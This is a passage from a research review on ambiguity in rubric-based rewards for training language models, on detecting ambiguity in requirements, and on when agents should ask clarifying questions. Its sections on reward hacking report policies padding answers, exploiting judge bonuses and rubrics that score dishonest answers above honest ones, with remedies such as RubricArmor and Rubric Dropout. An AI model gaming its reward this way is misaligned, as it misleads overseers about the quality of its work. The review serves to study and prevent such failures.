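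On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised the answers' completeness by 1.07 points but lowered their conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format, while only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. The policy could therefore raise its reward by adding material. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of false claims rose. The strong judge was mostly right that the answers contained what the rubrics required, so its accuracy did not prevent the decline.

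The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, since they did not retrain the policy with more balanced rubrics. The judges without rubrics also had criteria, because their prompt asked them to rate conciseness and factual correctness, and to score a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. The comparison therefore partly shows a disagreement between two sets of criteria, although most patients would probably prefer the set given to the judges without rubrics.

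These rubrics are underspecified rather than ambiguous in the narrow sense, because no phrase in them has a second reading that makes padding acceptable. A folder rubric would have the same fault if it gave points for each old file deleted and for the final message but left out the accountant's spreadsheet.

Writing down a missing requirement may not be enough. *QUBRIC* (2026), a study of how questions and rubrics fit together, reports a training run in which some criteria limited what an answer could include. Success on these "must not" criteria fell by 30 percentage points during the run, while success on reasoning criteria rose by 91. The two groups had similar weights, but longer answers satisfied the reasoning criteria and broke the limits. When the researchers designed the questions and rubrics together, success improved on every category of criterion.

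Another remedy adds a general penalty for padding and mistakes. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) combines coverage, which is how much of the rubric an answer satisfies, with precision, which depends on whether the answer's content is necessary and factually correct. It uses a standard formula that gives a high score only when both parts are high:

F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

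Suppose a long answer has a coverage of 0.9 and a precision of 0.5, while a shorter one has 0.7 and 0.9. Coverage alone favours the long answer, but the harmonic mean of the two measures is about 0.64 for the long answer and 0.79 for the shorter one. The rubric's writer no longer has to foresee each kind of padding, although the word "necessary" is still vague.

### Rubrics written by language models

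Developers increasingly have language models write the rubrics, so the first condition depends on how well a model interprets the objective. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes omitted criteria from underspecified ones. In its example of omission, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In its example of underspecification, a criterion asks for a definition of convergence without specifying what it must contain, and an incorrect definition passes.

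Their system, RubricArmor, looks for such gaps before training starts:

1. A language model writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion and still be poor.
2. The judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another model checks that it really has a serious defect.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The system keeps the revision only if the poor answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

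The system repeats this for up to seven rounds. The researchers tested the finished rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the system only described possible defects without writing the poor answers, accuracy was 71.7%. On one set of tests, rubrics grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on average, so the gain seems to come mainly from better criteria rather than longer lists.

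The improvement carried over to trained policies, where RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. With the smallest policy, they produced a length-adjusted win rate of 24.3% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 18.2% for the one-attempt rubrics. This is good evidence that repairing criteria can improve the agent, but the training results do not separate the effect of filling omissions from that of clarifying loose criteria.

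RubricArmor also relies on a model to decide what counts as a defect. If that model applied "that nobody uses" only to the logs, it would find no defect in a run that deleted the accountant's report, and the rubric would not change.

A rubric can also hide a contradiction in the request. *ImpossibleRubrics* contains 169 tasks that call for a conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support. In one, the user wants a single definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, and wants the answer to be faithful to a set of documents. The documents report no trials of prevention, so no answer can do both. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric with a clear criterion that resolved this contradiction wrongly. It gave full credit for answering "0.0%", reasoning that no trials meant no chance of prevention. An answer that followed this reasoning scored 100 out of 100 on the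 rubric, while an honest answer explaining the problem scored 36.

An attacking model that could read the rubric found a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as the honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubric. On a harder set of 45 tasks, the lowest rate was 36%. The attacker never succeeded on those 45 tasks when the rubrics followed a prepared statement of which claims the evidence allowed. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of evidence lowered the rates for three models, from 36%, 42% and 67% to 22%, 36% and 49%, but two of these drops could be due to chance.

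The same request can also, by chance, produce a sound reward on one attempt and a faulty one on another. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 of those tasks the attacker could exploit some of the rubrics but not others.

These rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers. For the same rubrics, answers and scores, the measured rate was 33.3% when Claude Opus 5 checked for dishonesty and 75.6% when GPT-5.6-sol did. The benchmark also doesn't train any policies. A strong model that has read the rubric can show that an answer requiring less work exists, but a policy in training usually has to find it by trial and error.

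### Whether the policy finds the cheaper reading

A flaw in the reward has no effect on training until the policy produces behaviour that benefits from it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by adding one known flaw at a time to an ordinary judge:

training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

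Here b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer and a particular format. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, once for each feature on each of two datasets, one of medical questions and one of general instructions. In six of the eight runs, the training reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell. In the other two, which rewarded blessings on general instructions and the format on medical questions, the model did not learn to exploit the bonus. The researchers suspect that it rarely produced the rewarded feature in these runs and so seldom received the bonus.

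The six policies that did exploit the bonus started at very different times, between steps 68 and 478. To explain this, the researchers looked at the first 60 steps and measured how often the feature appeared in successful answers compared with unsuccessful ones. They used an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the feature among successful answers / odds of the feature among unsuccessful answers

A ratio above 1 means the feature and success tend to occur together. In both datasets, exploitation started later when the ratio was lower, though six runs can show only an association. If a shortcut often accompanies good work, ordinary training may encourage it before the policy has learned to rely on it.

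If the pattern holds, the folder request is a worrying case. Most old reports are probably unused, so deleting by date would often give the right result. A policy could learn this shortcut early, and it would look like progress until a folder contained an old report that somebody still used.

The policy must also be able to produce the behaviour reliably. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format 66% of the time and the other three at least 95% of the time. In the run where the policy did exploit the format bonus, the behaviour spread more slowly than in the others. All four features were irrelevant extras rather than interpretations of a criterion, so the study supports the third condition but doesn't show which kinds of ambiguity meet it.

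Another approach is to make shortcuts less dependable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics, then had both the training judge and a stronger judge grade them on separate benchmarks. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The training judge's mistakes almost all favoured the policy, and it wrongly rejected at most 3.1% of criteria.

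Their remedy removes randomly chosen criteria from the reward at each training step, the same ones for every answer to a given question. Removing about half the criteria raised the largest model's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The best scores during training barely changed in medicine and rose slightly in science, so the method mainly reduced the later decline. Removing about 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, as did giving extra weight to the criteria on which the policy's answers differed most.

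*Rubric Dropout* leaves the wording of every criterion unchanged, which limits what it can do about ambiguity. If each criterion has a probability f of removal, then before the usual rescaling:

average advantage with dropout = (1 − f) × advantage with the full rubric

Randomly removing criteria makes the reward noisier, especially for behaviour that depends on a single criterion, but it does not supply the intended reading. If a judge always applies "that nobody uses" only to the logs, the policy still gains, on average, from deleting the accountant's report.

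The study also gives some evidence about vagueness. Many of its rubrics share general criteria such as "well-organized", and a policy can try to satisfy these by using the same layout in every answer. Late in training without dropout, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. A more precise definition would help but might not remove the problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that a content policy can define "harmful content" clearly and still leave many borderline cases for the judge to decide.

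### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary the kind of ambiguity in a criterion and measure what the trained policy does. Shan and Shao name ambiguity and underspecification as the main causes of "linguistic reward hacking", in which a policy satisfies a rubric's wording but not its intended meaning, but they class this account as a synthesis of existing work rather than an established finding. *Masked IRL* comes close to such a study in robotics, but its reward does not come from a judge applying written criteria.

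An experiment could use simulated folders, where a program can check which files remain. Researchers would write a clear rubric for each folder and five altered versions, each with one fault: a lexical, syntactic or pragmatic ambiguity, a vague term or an omission. For example, "cleared the old logs" is lexically ambiguous because "cleared" could mean emptied or deleted. The judge, the starting model and the folders would stay the same across versions.

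Two further versions would serve as controls. The first would reword the clear criteria without making them ambiguous, because a change in wording might itself affect training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), another study of rubric rewards, used a similar control that restated each criterion one to one and kept its weight. The second control would keep the clear wording and add mistakes to the judge's verdicts at a known rate, which would help separate the effects of ambiguity from those of plain error.

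The ambiguous versions should also be about equally ambiguous, or a difference between two kinds might only mean that one example was worse than the other. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, offer a way to check. They ask a group of raters whether a rule permits a specific case and whether it prohibits it, and combine the answers into an average m between 0 and 1. The rule's ambiguity for that case is

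4 × m × (1 − m)

The score is 0 when all raters agree and 1 when they are evenly split. If 70% of raters say that a criterion allows the accountant's report to go, the criterion scores 0.84 for that case. Its overall score is the average over many cases. Omissions would need separate treatment, since raters may agree about a rubric that leaves something out. The unintended readings should also be about equally easy to satisfy, because the advantage of a shortcut depends on how often careful work succeeds.

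After training, the researchers would test each policy on new folders where the readings require different actions. As in the rewording test for a finished agent, they would measure the effect of each fault by how much more often a policy trained on the altered rubric followed the unintended reading than one trained on the clear rubric.

Researchers should also record whether the judge adopted the unintended reading, so that they can tell which condition failed when an ambiguity did not survive. If matched lexical and syntactic ambiguities had similar effects, the difficulty of satisfying the alternative reading would matter more than its linguistic source.

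The experiment would take a lot of compute but would be feasible. Each of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs took about a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and they had enough compute for only one run per setting. At that scale, five runs for each of the eight versions would take about 23,000 GPU-hours, though a smaller policy would need fewer.

Without such an experiment, any ranking of the kinds of ambiguity has to rely on indirect evidence. The last row of the table covers judge errors for comparison.

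| Kind | Does it tend to survive? | Evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical ambiguity | Sometimes, if the rubric repeats the word and the context does not settle its sense | Substituted concepts made up about 8% of wrong credits, but most look like errors | Weak |
| Syntactic ambiguity | Probably less often, because a writer can remove it by rewording, though possibly in favour of the wrong reading | Missed conjuncts were the most common failure, but the grading instructions required every part | Weak |
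| Pragmatic ambiguity | Probably, where nobody has settled whether implied content counts | Inferred content made up 17.9% of wrong credits, and the grading instructions did not cover it | Weak to moderate |
| Vagueness | Probably, especially in general criteria that recur across tasks | Policies trained on such rubrics drifted towards fixed layouts, and definitions leave borderline cases | Moderate, but no study isolates it |
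| Underspecification | Yes, even with a strong judge | Trained answers scored higher on the rubrics while becoming longer and less accurate, and repairing rubrics improved policies | Fairly firm, though the link to omissions is partly correlational |
| Contradiction | It can, if the rubric's writer hides the conflict | Generated rubrics gave dishonest answers at least as many marks as honest ones on 8% to 26% of impossible tasks | Firm for rubrics, untested in trained policies |
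| Clear criterion, misread by the judge (an error) | Yes, especially with a weak judge | Wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% of new credits in medicine under the weak judge | Firm for the models tested |

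## Finding ambiguity before the agent acts

A developer can discover that a rubric has two readings without training a policy on it. Requirements engineers have long searched documents for ambiguity before anyone builds from them. They mainly use four methods: they inspect the text with a checklist, use software to match suspicious words and patterns, compare the interpretations of independent readers, and translate the text into a formal language.

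### Inspection with checklists

Kamsties and Paech (2000) argue in *Taming Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* that asking inspectors whether each sentence is ambiguous hardly helps, because an inspector who has already settled on one meaning will answer no. A checklist of specific faults is better. Inspectors using the one that Kamsties and colleagues propose check, for example, whether a word could mean one object or a whole class, whether "it" could refer to several things, and whether "after" could refer to more than one event.

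Checklists are less effective at finding ambiguities between sentences that are pages apart. To find these, Kamsties and colleagues have the inspector list how each requirement relates to others, such as by conflicting with them, adding detail to them or constraining them. They apply this to a nuclear power plant safety system that sends a signal to start safety equipment when the pressure falls too low. An operator can block the signal by pressing a button, but another requirement permits "a manual block" only while the pressure is below a threshold. An inspector who tries to write down what this requirement constrains will find that it could be either pressing the button or the whole period of the block. If the pressure rises above the threshold during a block, the block can continue under the first reading but must end under the second.

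A checklist can't supply knowledge that the inspector lacks. In an example from Kamsties and Paech, a bank waives its monthly charge if the customer "maintains a minimum balance". An inspector will probably see nothing wrong with this unless they picture the balance falling between paydays and ask whether the bank means the average balance or the balance on every day. Length is also a problem, since practitioners usually ignore long lists of writing rules.

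### Matching words and patterns

Software tools such as QuARS and NASA's ARM can do some of the searching by highlighting words and phrases that often signal a defect. Users can add terms from their own field. These tools are quick, but they can flag a word whose meaning is obvious from context.

Kiyavitskaya, Zeni and colleagues tried a more general measure in *Requirements for Tools for Ambiguity Identification and Measurement*. Their prototype adds up the number of dictionary meanings for all the words in a sentence and colours the sentence green, yellow or red. Common words have so many meanings that almost any long sentence gets a high score. In two short specifications, a similar score correlated with sentence length in words at 0.92 and 0.95, so it measured little else. They also compared the prototype with an earlier tool on a 17-sentence description of a video rental shop. The tools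 used different dictionaries and rarely gave the same sentences their highest ambiguity ratings, but between them they marked every sentence as at least somewhat ambiguous.

When the researchers read the description themselves, they found serious problems that the earlier tool had missed. The most common were passive verbs, different words for the same thing, and "the" before things that hadn't been mentioned yet. For example, "The customer's account number is entered" leaves unclear whether the customer or an employee enters it. Similarly, a rubric criterion that reads "approval was obtained" leaves unclear whose approval counts.

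Kiyavitskaya and colleagues conclude that a tool should show potential ambiguities and leave the decision to a person, because any tool will miss some ambiguities and flag some harmless sentences, and the reader may know something that settles the meaning. They therefore propose one tool to find suspicious sentences and another to show what is suspicious about each. Some tools instead avoid producing too many warnings by choosing a default meaning. Kamsties and colleagues object that this silent resolution in effect misinterprets the text without anyone being aware of it.

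The person who makes the decision should not guess either. Kiyavitskaya and colleagues want analysts to take each ambiguity back to the people who need the system. The researchers had no real shop owner to ask when they rewrote the video shop description, so they made what they considered arbitrary but reasonable assumptions. The new version is much clearer, but it makes every tape due after seven days, although the original never mentions a rental period. A language model asked to tidy up a system prompt could invent a rule in the same way, and later readers would assume somebody had chosen it.

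### Comparing readers and translating into logic

Kamsties and colleagues regard comparing different readers' interpretations as the most effective approach. Several people each write down what a requirement means, and somebody compares the answers. Nobody has to notice an ambiguity, because each person reports only their own reading. However, the method is practical only for small sets of requirements, and it fails when all the readers make the same wrong assumption.

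Readers can also appear to agree when they do not. *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (de Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) describes a requirement for an "overview of old and new values with difference percentages". Three professionals interpreted it the same way, but they might have written different formulas, because the difference between an old value of 80 and a new value of 100 is 25% of the old value but 20% of the new one.

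Writing the formula down would expose that disagreement, which is a good reason to translate requirements into a formal language, where each statement has a precise meaning. But the translator has to interpret the sentence first, and may pick one reading without noticing that there are others. Kamsties and Paech say that the requirement then becomes "unambiguously wrong". For example, an engineer diagramming a system that must "raise an alert" has to decide whether it does so once or for as long as the danger lasts, but can decide without asking anyone. The client often can't read the notation well enough to catch the mistake, and a simulation will reveal it only if somebody simulates a case where the readings differ.

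### Does looking for ambiguity pay?

Kamsties and colleagues tested some of these practices on students at two German universities. Students who built a formal or semi-formal model of a document detected 9% of its ambiguities. Students who inspected the document detected 18% with a general technique and 25% with a technique adapted to the kind of system. In both cases, a team of three spent 4.5 hours in total.

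This did not alarm the researchers, because the students who built models still interpreted 72% of the ambiguities correctly. It is reasonable to conclude that ordinary software can be checked selectively, since later testing gives people another chance to catch the rest, but the result is less reassuring for an agent that can delete files as soon as it has read the request.

de Bruijn and Dekkers studied a project to build a data-processing system, which took more than 40,000 hours instead of the planned 10,000 and was cancelled after independent testers reported over 100 blocking problems. The contractor thought that ambiguous requirements had caused many of them. When three professionals interpreted a sample of 102 requirements, they disagreed about 66. Two reviewers using a checklist based on Berry and colleagues' handbook judged about 80% of the sample ambiguous, and a program that analyses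 grammar found more than one possible structure in 94 of the requirements. The professionals disagreed about ten requirements that the reviewers had considered clear.

Yet ambiguity caused only one of the 40 serious problems that de Bruijn and Dekkers analysed, even though they had deliberately included five that looked likely to stem from it. They blamed ambiguity only if the system satisfied one valid reading of the requirement, the testers rejected it because of another, and clearer wording would have prevented the dispute. They did not count cases where the testers objected only to a design choice that the requirement left to the contractor. In the one case that qualified, the system had to process batches of data within "a reasonable time frame", a phrase that is vague rather than strictly ambiguous. Improving the speed took about 550 hours, or roughly 2% of the overrun.

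Missing requirements seem to have caused more trouble than ambiguous ones. Five of the 40 problems had no corresponding requirement. The contractor had accepted another 27 as faulty work, but when the researchers re-examined 13 of these, they found that nine had no corresponding requirement either. In the evidence on rubrics, too, omissions did clearer damage than ambiguous wording.

de Bruijn and Dekkers think that ambiguity did little harm because the team knew from the start that the document was unclear. The team held workshops with the customer and wrote an elaborate design. Clarifying the requirements was itself a substantial cost, and the records don't show how much of the overrun it explains. The researchers also speculate that a document that looks good could be riskier, because developers would have less reason to question it. One project can't settle that, but the suggestion is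 plausible.

In the doctoral thesis *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, which Berry supervised, Ribeiro (2016) looked for ambiguities that teams had not noticed, including unclear pronouns, plurals and uses of "only". Three specifications averaged one every 15 pages, ranging from one every three pages to one every 56. The chief requirements engineer of each project then reviewed the ones likely to matter most. None had caused expensive damage, apparently because the engineers had all unconsciously chosen the same reading. Ribeiro concludes that not looking for these ambiguities would have been the cheapest option for these projects.

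The engineers in these studies dealt with ambiguity either by talking to the customer or by sharing enough background to reach the same interpretation. An agent is less able to do either. It can message the user, but only if it recognises that it needs to, and people don't hold workshops to clarify short requests. Its training has given it much of the general knowledge that people share, which is probably why it understands most requests correctly, but not knowledge of a particular office's habits. If the agent confidently reports that the folder is clean, the user has as little reason to ask questions as the readers of a good-looking specification.

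For a judge, the people who write the rubric have to hold the workshop before training starts.

### Language models as detectors

Most research on automatic detection predates current language models. *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering: A Systematic Mapping of AI-Based Approaches* (Torres, Antonelli and Thomas, 2026) classified 41 studies published between 2004 and 2025. Of these, 71% used hand-written rules or similar methods, and 15% used models based on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Linguistic ambiguity was covered in 88% of the studies, but only 27% covered pragmatic (context-dependent) ambiguity, which the mapping counts as one kind of linguistic ambiguity. If most ambiguities in real documents depend on context, as Kamsties and colleagues found, researchers have concentrated on the easier part of the problem.

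None of the 41 studies examined acceptance criteria, the conditions software must meet before the customer accepts it. These are probably the closest thing in software engineering to a rubric. Only three studies contributed a dataset or benchmark, and large industrial trials were rare, so it is difficult to compare the methods or know how well they would work on a real project.

Yang and colleagues tested language models as detectors on Orchid, their collection of ambiguous programming tasks. They asked each model whether a description was ambiguous and, if so, why. Two measures matter here:

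precision = ambiguous descriptions flagged / all descriptions flagged

recall = ambiguous descriptions flagged / all ambiguous descriptions

Claude-3.5 flagged 97% of the lexically ambiguous descriptions in the HumanEval+ tasks, but its precision was only 50.8%. Each ambiguous description had one clear original, so a model that flagged everything would have had a precision of 50%. Claude-3.5's figures imply that it also flagged about 94% of the clear descriptions. No model had a precision above 58.5% for any kind of ambiguity. Some of the false alarms may have been justified, because the researchers had removed worked examples that might have resolved real ambiguities in the original descriptions. Even so, warnings on nearly every description give a developer almost no help in deciding which ones to clarify.

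The models were also weak at locating the ambiguity. Yang and colleagues report that the share of answers at the "localization" level was rarely above 23%, but this understates how often the models found the ambiguous phrase. They counted each answer only at the highest level it reached, so the figure excludes answers that found the right phrase and also offered readings of it. The table shows Claude-3.5's results on the ambiguous HumanEval+ descriptions.

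| Kind | Not flagged (%) | Flagged, source not identified (%) | Source identified (%) | Readings or options offered as well (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 3.0 | 31.1 | 6.1 | 59.8 |
| Syntactic | 6.1 | 48.8 | 12.2 | 32.9 |
| Semantic | 3.0 | 29.9 | 17.1 | 50.0 |
| "Vagueness" (omitted details) | 1.2 | 28.7 | 7.9 | 62.2 |

The last two columns together show that Claude-3.5 found the source of about two thirds of the lexical and semantic ambiguities but only 45% of the syntactic ones. GPT-4 also did worst on syntactic ambiguity in these tasks. The folder request has this kind of ambiguity, so a model might well warn the user about the word "old" but miss that it's unclear what "that nobody uses" applies to. The models are fairly old, and newer ones may do better. The researchers' prompt may also explain some of the poor results, because it was close to the unhelpful checklist question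 of whether a requirement is ambiguous.

### Simulated readers with different knowledge

A method from 2026 tries to find pragmatic ambiguity by simulating readers who know different amounts. Nair and Anish (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, give the example of a system that must provide "real-time analytics". A software engineer might expect updates within milliseconds, a system administrator every minute, and a manager once a day. Their method works as follows:

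1. A language model lists the terms in a requirement that might be ambiguous and writes a question about each.
2. The system searches the rest of the specification for answers. If it finds them all, it treats the requirement as clear.
3. Otherwise, it searches three collections of Wikipedia articles, which stand in for a novice, an intermediate reader and an expert. For one document, these contained 99, 5,385 and 31,774 pages.
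4. It compares the passages it finds. If no set of three, one from each collection, is similar enough, it flags the requirement.

Nair and Anish tested this on two transport specifications with 288 requirements, 76 of which experts had marked as pragmatically ambiguous. They used 60% of the requirements to set the similarity threshold and tested the method on the rest. GPT-4o-mini, the best of four small models, had an average recall of 0.75. Its F2 score, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight, was also 0.75. This is promising, but the test included only about 30 ambiguous requirements. The experts had also seen interpretations written by GPT-4 for readers with different levels of knowledge, which could have brought their labels closer to the method's definition of ambiguity.

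Its errors show the limits of the approach. The model missed the ambiguity in a requirement to work out how severe a pothole was from vehicle data, because it found no suspicious term. For another requirement, it generated the right question about "data submission errors", but the three collections returned passages that were equally vague and therefore similar. Nair and Anish say that they model only relative differences in knowledge, not real stakeholders. Wikipedia would not show, for example, that an accountant opens a particular report every month. The method can also suggest a clearer requirement, but Nair and Anish insist that an analyst must check it against what the system is supposed to do.

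### Formalising a requirement several ways

Another approach combines reader comparison with formal translation. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, in which a language model translates the same requirement into logic five times. A solver, a program that searches for situations satisfying a logical formula, then checks whether the translations are equivalent. If two differ, the system flags the requirement, and the solver can supply a situation in which one translation holds and the other fails.

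Suppose one translation of the folder request applies both "old" and "that nobody uses" to reports and logs, while another applies the second phrase only to logs. For any report or log f, they would be:

- delete(f) ⇔ old(f) ∧ unused(f)
- delete(f) ⇔ old(f) ∧ (report(f) ∨ unused(f))

The symbols ∧ and ∨ mean "and" and "or", and ⇔ means "exactly when". The solver applies the behavioural definition of ambiguity by looking for a file that one rule deletes and the other keeps. It would find an old report that somebody still uses, such as the accountant's. The user can say whether that file should be deleted without knowing any logic.

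Five translations are not many, though. If the model chooses one of two readings with probability q each time, independently, then

probability of missing the ambiguity = q⁵ + (1 − q)⁵

The check misses the ambiguity 6% of the time when q is 50%, 59% when q is 90%, and 90% when q is 98%. It therefore works best when the model is equally likely to choose either reading and worst when it is much more likely to choose one, which is also when an agent is most likely to act without asking. Using different models, or prompts that tell the model to look for an alternative reading, might help, provided the responses don't all favour the same reading.

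False alarms are also likely. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), who work on translating requirements for safety-critical systems, report that language models often produce incorrect translations that need extensive checking. Suppose a model mistranslates a clear requirement 10% of the time, and a wrong translation is never equivalent to a correct one. At least one of five translations would be wrong about 41% of the time, and the system would usually flag the requirement as ambiguous. Someone who looks at the situation where the translations differ should often be able to tell whether the requirement is ambiguous or a translation is wrong. If one translation makes no sense as a reading of the sentence, the model has probably made a mistake.

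VERIMED repeats the process until all the translations are equivalent, then shows the clarified requirement to the user. It would be safer to also show the user the file that the readings treated differently, because a question about one file is easier to answer than one about revised wording.

*ClarifySTL* (2026) addresses the old complaint that clients can't read formal notation. It turns a request into several candidate formulas in a logic for describing how signals change over time, and a language model translates them back into ordinary language. The model then compares these translations with the original request and writes questions for the user. But translating back could hide the difference between two formulas if both come out as "delete old reports and logs that nobody uses".

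At least one commercial product includes a similar check. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes an optional step in which a coding tool translates a specification into logic before generating any design or code. The tool flags acceptance criteria that have several plausible interpretations and presents each as a question with two options. The user can choose an answer or let a language model choose. Letting the model choose is convenient, but Kiyavitskaya and colleagues wanted a person to find out which reading was intended.

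### Checking a rubric or a system prompt

The same practices can be applied to text that steers an agent, and they have the same blind spots there. Here is what each might reveal in the folder request.

| Practice | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | "Old" has no starting point, and "that nobody uses" can apply to one noun or both | The fact that an accountant still opens the 2022 report |
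| Word list | "Old" and "clean" | Which nouns "that nobody uses" applies to |
| Independent readers | Disagreement about an old report still in use | An assumption they all share, such as that the folder holds only copies |
| Several formal versions | A file that one version deletes and another keeps | Anything the formulas leave out, such as permission to delete a colleague's file |

A developer can check how a judge reads an ambiguous rubric criterion before training starts. Suppose the criterion is "Deleted the old reports and logs that nobody uses, and no other files". The developer writes two clearer versions, the first requiring deleted reports to be both old and unused, and the second requiring them only to be old. The judge then marks the same sample runs under all three criteria. The sample must include a run that deletes the accountant's report, which is old but still used, and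 a run that keeps it. If the judge's marks under the original criterion match those under the second version, the judge is applying "that nobody uses" only to the logs.

The developer should mark the runs too, ideally before seeing the judge's verdicts. Two or three colleagues could also mark them independently, to reveal readings the developer hasn't thought of. This might take a few hours, which is a small expense compared with a training run. Marking won't reveal a requirement that everyone has forgotten, so the developer should also look for poor runs that earn full marks.

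A system prompt usually contains many instructions, so it makes sense to list how they affect one another, as inspectors did for the nuclear safety system. Suppose a prompt includes both "Approval must be obtained before shared files are deleted" and "Complete tasks without unnecessary interruptions." An inspector would have to decide whether a request for approval counts as an unnecessary interruption. "Approval" is also ambiguous in the same way as "manual block", since it could mean approval for each deletion or a single approval for the whole task. The passive verb leaves open whether the user can give approval or only the file's owner can. A developer could resolve all three ambiguities by writing, "Before you delete a shared file, ask its owner to approve that deletion, even if this interrupts the task."

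De Bruijn and Dekkers took about half a day to rewrite five ambiguous requirements, not including any checking of the new wording with the customer. Their average length rose from 25 words to 46. The professionals then gave a single interpretation for each of four requirements. The fifth still contained a vague word, and replacing it would have forced a particular solution on the developers when the customer had wanted to leave them a choice.

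A developer can check a rubric or a system prompt for ambiguity before anyone relies on it. But nobody can check in advance the request a user will type next month, or the folder it will refer to. Whether the ambiguity in "that nobody uses" matters may depend on a single file, and the agent may be the first to see both the request and that file.

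## When an agent should ask rather than act

An agent that finds the accountant's report in the folder can ask the user about it before deleting anything. But every question takes the user's time, and an agent that asked about every file would save them no work. The agent has to weigh what it could gain from the answer against the time it would take the user to reply.

### The value of an answer

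This comparison comes from decision analysis. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that analysts typically measure the value of information as the expected monetary benefit of learning an uncertain fact before choosing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats an agent's decision to stop and ask for clarification as a special case. In words:

net value of a question = expected result of acting after the answer − best expected result without it − cost of asking

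The agent should ask only if the net value is positive. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the net value of a question q as

[sum over possible answers y of P(y) × V(beliefs after y)] − V(beliefs now) − c

V is the expected result of the best action available under the agent's beliefs, and c is the cost of asking.

Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance the phrase "that nobody uses" applies only to the logs, which would mean the user wants the accountant's report deleted. Doing what the user intended is worth 10 points, doing nothing is worth 0, and asking subtracts 4. For now, assume that without an answer the agent can only follow the more likely reading or do nothing.

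| | A wrong deletion costs 100 | A wrong deletion costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the likelier reading | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Best result without asking | 0 | 7.4 |
| Result of acting after the answer | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the answer | 10 | 2.6 |
| Net value, after the cost of asking | 6 | −1.4 |
| Best choice | Ask | Act |

With these numbers, asking becomes worthwhile once the loss from a wrong deletion exceeds 10. The answer is never worth more than 10, however large that loss, because the agent can always avoid it by doing nothing. If the penalty for asking were above 10, an agent facing a loss of 100 should leave the folder alone without asking.

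The agent is equally confident in both columns, so under a rule such as "ask if you are less than 90% sure" it would make the same choice in each. But to act without asking, it should be more than 96% sure if the penalty for a mistake is 100, and only 69% sure if the penalty is 3. Dong and colleagues raise this objection to confidence thresholds in general, because developers have to adjust them for every task and every penalty for asking.

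Dong and colleagues tested their method partly on a guessing game in which a correct animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. They compared it with rules such as asking a fixed number of questions or using a confidence threshold, with each rule tuned to the penalty per question. When each question deducted 0.05 points, their method scored 5.01 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 3.65 for the best alternative. But when each question deducted 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. The method could also have stopped asking, so it probably overestimated the value of the answers.

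### Choosing the question by information gain

An agent that decides to ask must also choose a question. One common method is to choose the question that should reduce uncertainty the most. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, define the expected information gain of a question Q as

the expected value, over possible answers A, of H(G | x) − H(G | x, Q, A)

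G is the user's goal, x is the conversation so far, and H is entropy, the measure used earlier for disagreement between judges. Here it measures how unsure the agent is about the goal.

If the agent considers all four readings of the folder request equally likely, the entropy over those readings is 2 bits. Asking whether to delete the 2021 log gains no information, because every reading deletes it. Asking whether to delete only files that are both old and unused separates one reading from the other three, and gains 0.81 bits on average. Asking about the accountant's report is better because it splits the readings evenly and gains 1 bit.

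Real goals are too varied for an agent to list them all, so Deng and colleagues instead measured how probable a language model considered the true goal before and after a question and answer, scored as the average log-probability per token. In one example, a customer wants to exchange some trainers and pay any difference with a gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange lowered the score from −3.26 to −3.32. Asking how they wanted to pay raised it to −2.62, because the answer included the gift card's number. Not asking counts as a gain of zero, so by this measure it is better than asking for confirmation.

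One study trained a small model to ask clarifying questions on behalf of other agents and tested it on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The average success rate across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, while the model asked 1.2 questions and added 0.3 steps per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate fell slightly, to 23.0%.

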